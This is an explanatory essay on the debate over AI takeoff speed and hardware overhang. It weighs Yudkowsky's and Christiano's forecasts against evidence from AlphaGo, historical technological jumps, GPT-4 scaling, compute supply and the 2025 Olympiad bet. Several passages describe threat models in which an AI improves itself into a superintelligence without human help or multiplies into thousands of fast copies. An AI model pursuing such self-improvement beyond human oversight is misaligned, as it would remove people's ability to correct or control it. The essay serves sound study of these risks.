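Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end GPUs would go from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group had built powerful AI. He thought a smaller jump was more likely, and gave about a 10% chance that a new method would produce one worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI could fully automate AI research. Byrnes answered that early versions of a brain-like system would probably do nothing that LLMs could not already do, so few people would bother to scale them up. He later studied how LLM algorithms had improved and said he stood by the post.

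Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an early version of a new method to work badly, but they disagree about whether it would be useful enough for anyone to give it a large cluster. If it is, the field uses the overhang gradually; otherwise, the compute is still idle when the method finally works.

### Racing to use up the overhang

Some people concluded from this that developers should build advanced AI sooner. If the best systems always need a large share of the world's compute, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of fast-thinking AIs, and society can adapt in stages. Waiting would let unused hardware pile up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that starting early would probably make takeoff slower for this reason, and that developers would find it easier to coordinate. A slower takeoff would also give researchers more time to study powerful systems and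 work out how to make them safe, which on this view justifies having less time before takeoff.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, responded in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that using all the hardware would not rule out a jump. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people. They saw much room for such improvements, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. They added that a large run-time overhang would remain once training ended.

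Their larger objection was about alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably care about what its designers want. They argued that nobody is close to solving it, and that building more AIs as early as possible does not solve it. They doubted that engineers would learn what they needed to know from a rapid series of smarter and smarter systems, even if none of the early ones could kill everyone.

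They also pointed out that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, and took this as proof that the argument had been an excuse. His conduct does not show that the argument was wrong, since someone else could make it sincerely. But a developer who wanted to keep the overhang small would have reason to slow hardware growth as well as to use existing hardware.

Yudkowsky called racing to avoid sudden jumps suicidal, even though he expected such jumps more than almost anyone else in the debate. He most feared the overhang that a still undiscovered method could exploit. Running today's AI on every available chip would not remove that overhang, because the first project to find such a method could still use those chips.

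## Where the two sides part, and the evidence on each point

On 22 September 2021, in the log of Shulman and Yudkowsky's exchange, Rohin Shah tried to sum up what the two sides shared. He wrote that both start from trends and accept that choosing the right one takes judgement. For example, someone can project world output forward at 3% a year, or project the speeding up of growth over the centuries instead. Both also think a trend can break when whatever drives it changes.

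The two sides disagree about what drives AI's impact. As Shah understood them, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believed in one underlying ability, something like general intelligence, which a system either lacks or has at human level or above. Christiano expected AI to gradually pick up more general rules of thumb and its impact to grow accordingly. Shah concluded that the two sides probably could not find a bet that would pay out before the final transition, because they agreed on nearly everything up to that point.

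Ajeya Cotra had described the same disagreement the day before by asking how long a given AI system would take to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. For a weak system, the answer is never. Cotra thought Yudkowsky expected the answer to drop from never to a fairly short time, while Christiano expected it to drop to a very long time and keep shrinking. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement and guessed that the time would halve each year.

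Shah's summary slightly oversimplifies the disagreement. Yudkowsky also thought that sudden improvements at programming or mathematics were more likely on his view than on Christiano's, and would become more likely as AGI approached. So events since 2021 provide some evidence, even though the final transition has not happened.

### AlphaGo

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky saw this as a break in the trend. He argued that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology, yet no series of slightly weaker programs had led up to it.

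Christiano answered with figures in the September chats between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, a stone being one step in the game's handicap system. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more hardware. That is close to the trend. DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, was much further ahead. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, Christiano calculated:

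3,200 points above the best 2012 program / 200 points a year = 16 years of progress

DeepMind had needed about five years, so AlphaZero arrived roughly 11 years early. Christiano subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and some more for inflated ratings, but his final best guess was still about ten years, up from his initial five or six. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight to make the leap look small. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014.

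Christiano attributed the jump in Go to money, telling Yudkowsky that a field jumps like this when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. Shulman agreed that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software, and said this was a big part of why he had bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee. If they were right, Go had something like an overhang, because the means to build a much stronger program existed before anyone thought the game worth the expense. Yudkowsky could accept this explanation and still expect AGI to come from a similarly neglected area of research.

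That possibility came up again in November, when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky initially thought it might falsify Christiano's view. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the best comparable method would have needed four times as much play. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold and then twofold over the previous two years, so another fourfold gain did not shock him, especially on a benchmark few people cared about.

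Christiano accepted that his view depends on AGI coming from mainstream research. He expected anything close to AGI to attract far more investment than language models did in 2021. A major application built on a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. The most important AI systems since 2021 have been language models, which developers were already investing in heavily. This favours Christiano so far, but Yudkowsky's prediction is about a system that nobody has built yet.

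### Jumps in other technologies

Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars or solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky was predicting something more like nuclear weapons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020), an AI Impacts study of how often technologies jump ahead of their earlier trends, examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's progress at the earlier rate. Five more each clearly added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from their trends by at least ten years, but the earlier records were too unclear for Grace to be confident about them. AlphaZero, at ten years ahead of its trend, is a borderline case by this measure.

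AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists large jumps in 15 of the 38 trends it covers, including doubtful cases. A random sample would contain far fewer jumps, because AI Impacts began by collecting about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt (AI Impacts, 2019).

The reasons for the jumps are more informative than the number of them. These four are among Grace's ten:

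| Event | Size of the jump | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | From about 2 times the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about 4,500 times | New physics, a huge project and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Shells reached 25 miles up; the earlier record was about 1 mile | Perhaps possible for some time, but not worth building |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times the speed of the fastest liner | Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough |
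| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | From around 30 to over 90 kelvin | A new class of materials |

Nuclear weapons and the superconductor support Yudkowsky's claim that new ideas can cause jumps. The Paris Gun looks more like an overhang, since engineers may have left an existing ability unused. The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can have a sudden effect. Aeroplanes improved every year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. AI could follow the same pattern if it keeps improving at a job but cannot do the whole job alone until it becomes reliable enough.

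Shulman thought the data favoured Christiano. He said that nuclear weapons were an extreme case even among the jumps, and that they came from the country with the most money to spend. The big gains in destructive power per dollar came later, with the hydrogen bomb. Christiano regarded the atomic bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched specifically for overhangs in several hundred graphs from the group's 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies. He looked for cases where an outside event had paused a technology while its main input kept improving, and where the technology then caught up quickly. The closest was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record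 in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

Heninger concluded that overhangs after a pause are at least uncommon. But he deliberately left out cases where a field gets stuck and then finds a new design, which is what worried Yudkowsky. One example he set aside is optical fibre, where the fourth generation of cables arrived late because engineers had to make three changes at once. Capacity then rose rapidly, but only enough to catch up with the earlier trend.

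### From GPT-3 to later models

The debaters also disagreed about how far anyone could predict AI's abilities from compute. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had cost $12 million to train. If Christiano was right, he reasoned, somebody should be willing to spend $120 million on GPT-4 within about two years. Better methods would also make each dollar go further. Yudkowsky first allowed a factor of four for this, but Shulman pointed to OpenAI's measurement that the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months. Over 24 months, that gives:

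10 × 2^(24/16) ≈ 28

Yudkowsky rounded this to "30x". He would not have been terribly surprised if GPT-4 had followed the benchmark trends without seeming much smarter in conversation. Shulman expected it to seem smarter as well as score higher, because people's impressions of earlier models had matched their scores. Scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so he was "pretty confident of the next couple", but not of ten more.

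Yudkowsky admitted that GPT-3 was noticeable evidence for Christiano's view. He objected that people who bet on a trend win a little each time it continues, lose much more when it stops, and can redraw the graph afterwards. For example, computer clock speeds rose reliably until the early 2000s, but people could still say after that that Moore's law was continuing by measuring something else.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Altman said it had cost more than $100 million. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, even before allowing for better methods. In its technical report, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Shulman was right about both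 the graphs and the impression GPT-4 would make. But the exam result also gives Yudkowsky some support, because a predictable fall in error produced a large change in what the model could do.

The nearest thing to the kink that Shulman said would change his mind came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to reason at length before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics Olympiad. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, solved 12%. OpenAI found that o1 kept improving with more compute, both in training and while answering, so the new method had room to scale. However, o1 was built on the kind of language model that the industry was already paying for, and competitors had similar systems within months.

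Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much extra hardware was worth. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling it might be worth about three months of software progress, and Christiano guessed about a year. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so it would be worth about 20 months by Yudkowsky's guess and more than six years by Christiano's. Christiano therefore had more reason than Yudkowsky to worry about spare compute that existing methods could use, if he had thought there was any. Yudkowsky worried about a better method that might get much more out of the same hardware.

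### How much compute was idle

In 2020, the largest technology companies had enough money to train models much larger than GPT-3. Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, estimated that GPT-3 had used about $5 million of compute, less than half the figure Yudkowsky later gave. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. Jones thought one of them could easily put $1 billion into a successor, and that existing budgets allowed models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. He feared that companies would start projects a hundred times larger within months.

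Chips were in shorter supply than money. Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A project a hundred times larger would therefore have needed a whole quarter's sales, and several companies could not have run such projects at once. Connecting half a million chips was also an unsolved problem.

Commenters asked why Google had not already used its money in this way. Branwen answered that Google and DeepMind did not believe that simply enlarging these models would work, while OpenAI did. This is close to what Yudkowsky called a secret, because the reserve was visible but most of the people who controlled it did not think it was worth using.

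Another 2020 post, hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, looked at chess. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The post estimated that a modern chess program could play at that level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Better software had cut the compute needed by a factor of about a hundred. So the hardware for champion-level chess was widely available early, but programmers took many years to improve the software, and no single discovery produced the whole gain.

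Developers took about five years to use up the overhang that Jones had identified. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Training compute therefore grew roughly 1,600-fold, doubling about every six months. Christiano's argument about spending half as much six months earlier implies the same doubling time, but for spending rather than compute. The overhang in 2020 was much larger than his argument would suggest, but companies still used it up over years rather than months.

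By late 2025 the limits on hardware supply were more obvious. In October Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company expected to stay short of data-centre capacity until at least mid-2026. In December the chipmaker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply more to larger customers, as AI data centres pushed up demand. Such shortages make it hard for the whole field to multiply its compute quickly, though a company could still move its existing chips to a new method.

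### Two forecasts about money

In 2021 Christiano expected annual research spending on AI and its hardware to reach something like trillions of dollars. In early 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest a combined total of more than $300 billion that year, much of it in data centres for AI. That is well short of trillions and mostly pays for construction and equipment rather than research, but it makes Christiano's figure look less extravagant than it did in 2021.

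Revenue from coding assistants has grown faster than Christiano expected. He told Yudkowsky that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. At that rate, a product earning $10 million in 2021 would earn $160 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its public release. The comparison is loose because the products differ and other companies had already been selling coding assistants for several years.

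Christiano was wrong to predict that Nvidia's markup would shrink. In the September chat, he and Yudkowsky discussed why the company could sell its chips at what Christiano called a tenfold markup. He thought Nvidia's lead would not last, since Google had caught up quickly with its own chips, and he predicted that compute would get cheaper as the markup shrank. Over the previous year he had moved most of his Nvidia investment into other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% in the year to January 2025, so its average price went from 2.9 times direct cost to 4 times.

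Nvidia's markup matters for overhang because it limits how much compute a given budget can buy. If competition forced Nvidia to sell near cost, the same budget could buy several times as many chips, provided factories could make them.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did eventually find something to bet on: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. The AI had to exist before the competition and work under the same time limits. Christiano gave an 8% chance that this would happen between 2022 and 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. They staked only credibility, measured in bits:

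If an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If none did: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results in July 2025. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought a gold-level result unlikely. Christiano had separately given an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and both companies' systems failed on that year's hardest, the sixth.

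Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that he would change his mind less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. He also explained that the bet was a poor test of their main disagreement because few people had invested in automated theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. His claim was about crowded and valuable fields. The result is evidence that AI progressed faster than he expected, but it is weak evidence about whether developers had compute to spare, because neither forecast depended on how much compute the winning system would use.

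### World output

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. The test is still undecided because output is growing at about 3% a year, which adds only 13% in four years. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites work by the economist William Nordhaus suggesting that most of the conditions for runaway economic growth are far from met. Much of the economy consists of physical work, such as cutting hair and looking after toddlers.

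Yudkowsky roughly predicted ordinary economic growth alongside very rapid AI progress in the years before the end, and Christiano's view implies the same for the years before a slow takeoff begins. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. The world has not had such a year.

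Yudkowsky also said he would take a rise in world output of only 10% more seriously if it came from a fourfold increase in computing hardware production, because the new machines could feed directly into further AI progress. Christiano expected hardware and software to make up 10% to 20% of the world economy by the time AI took over its own development.
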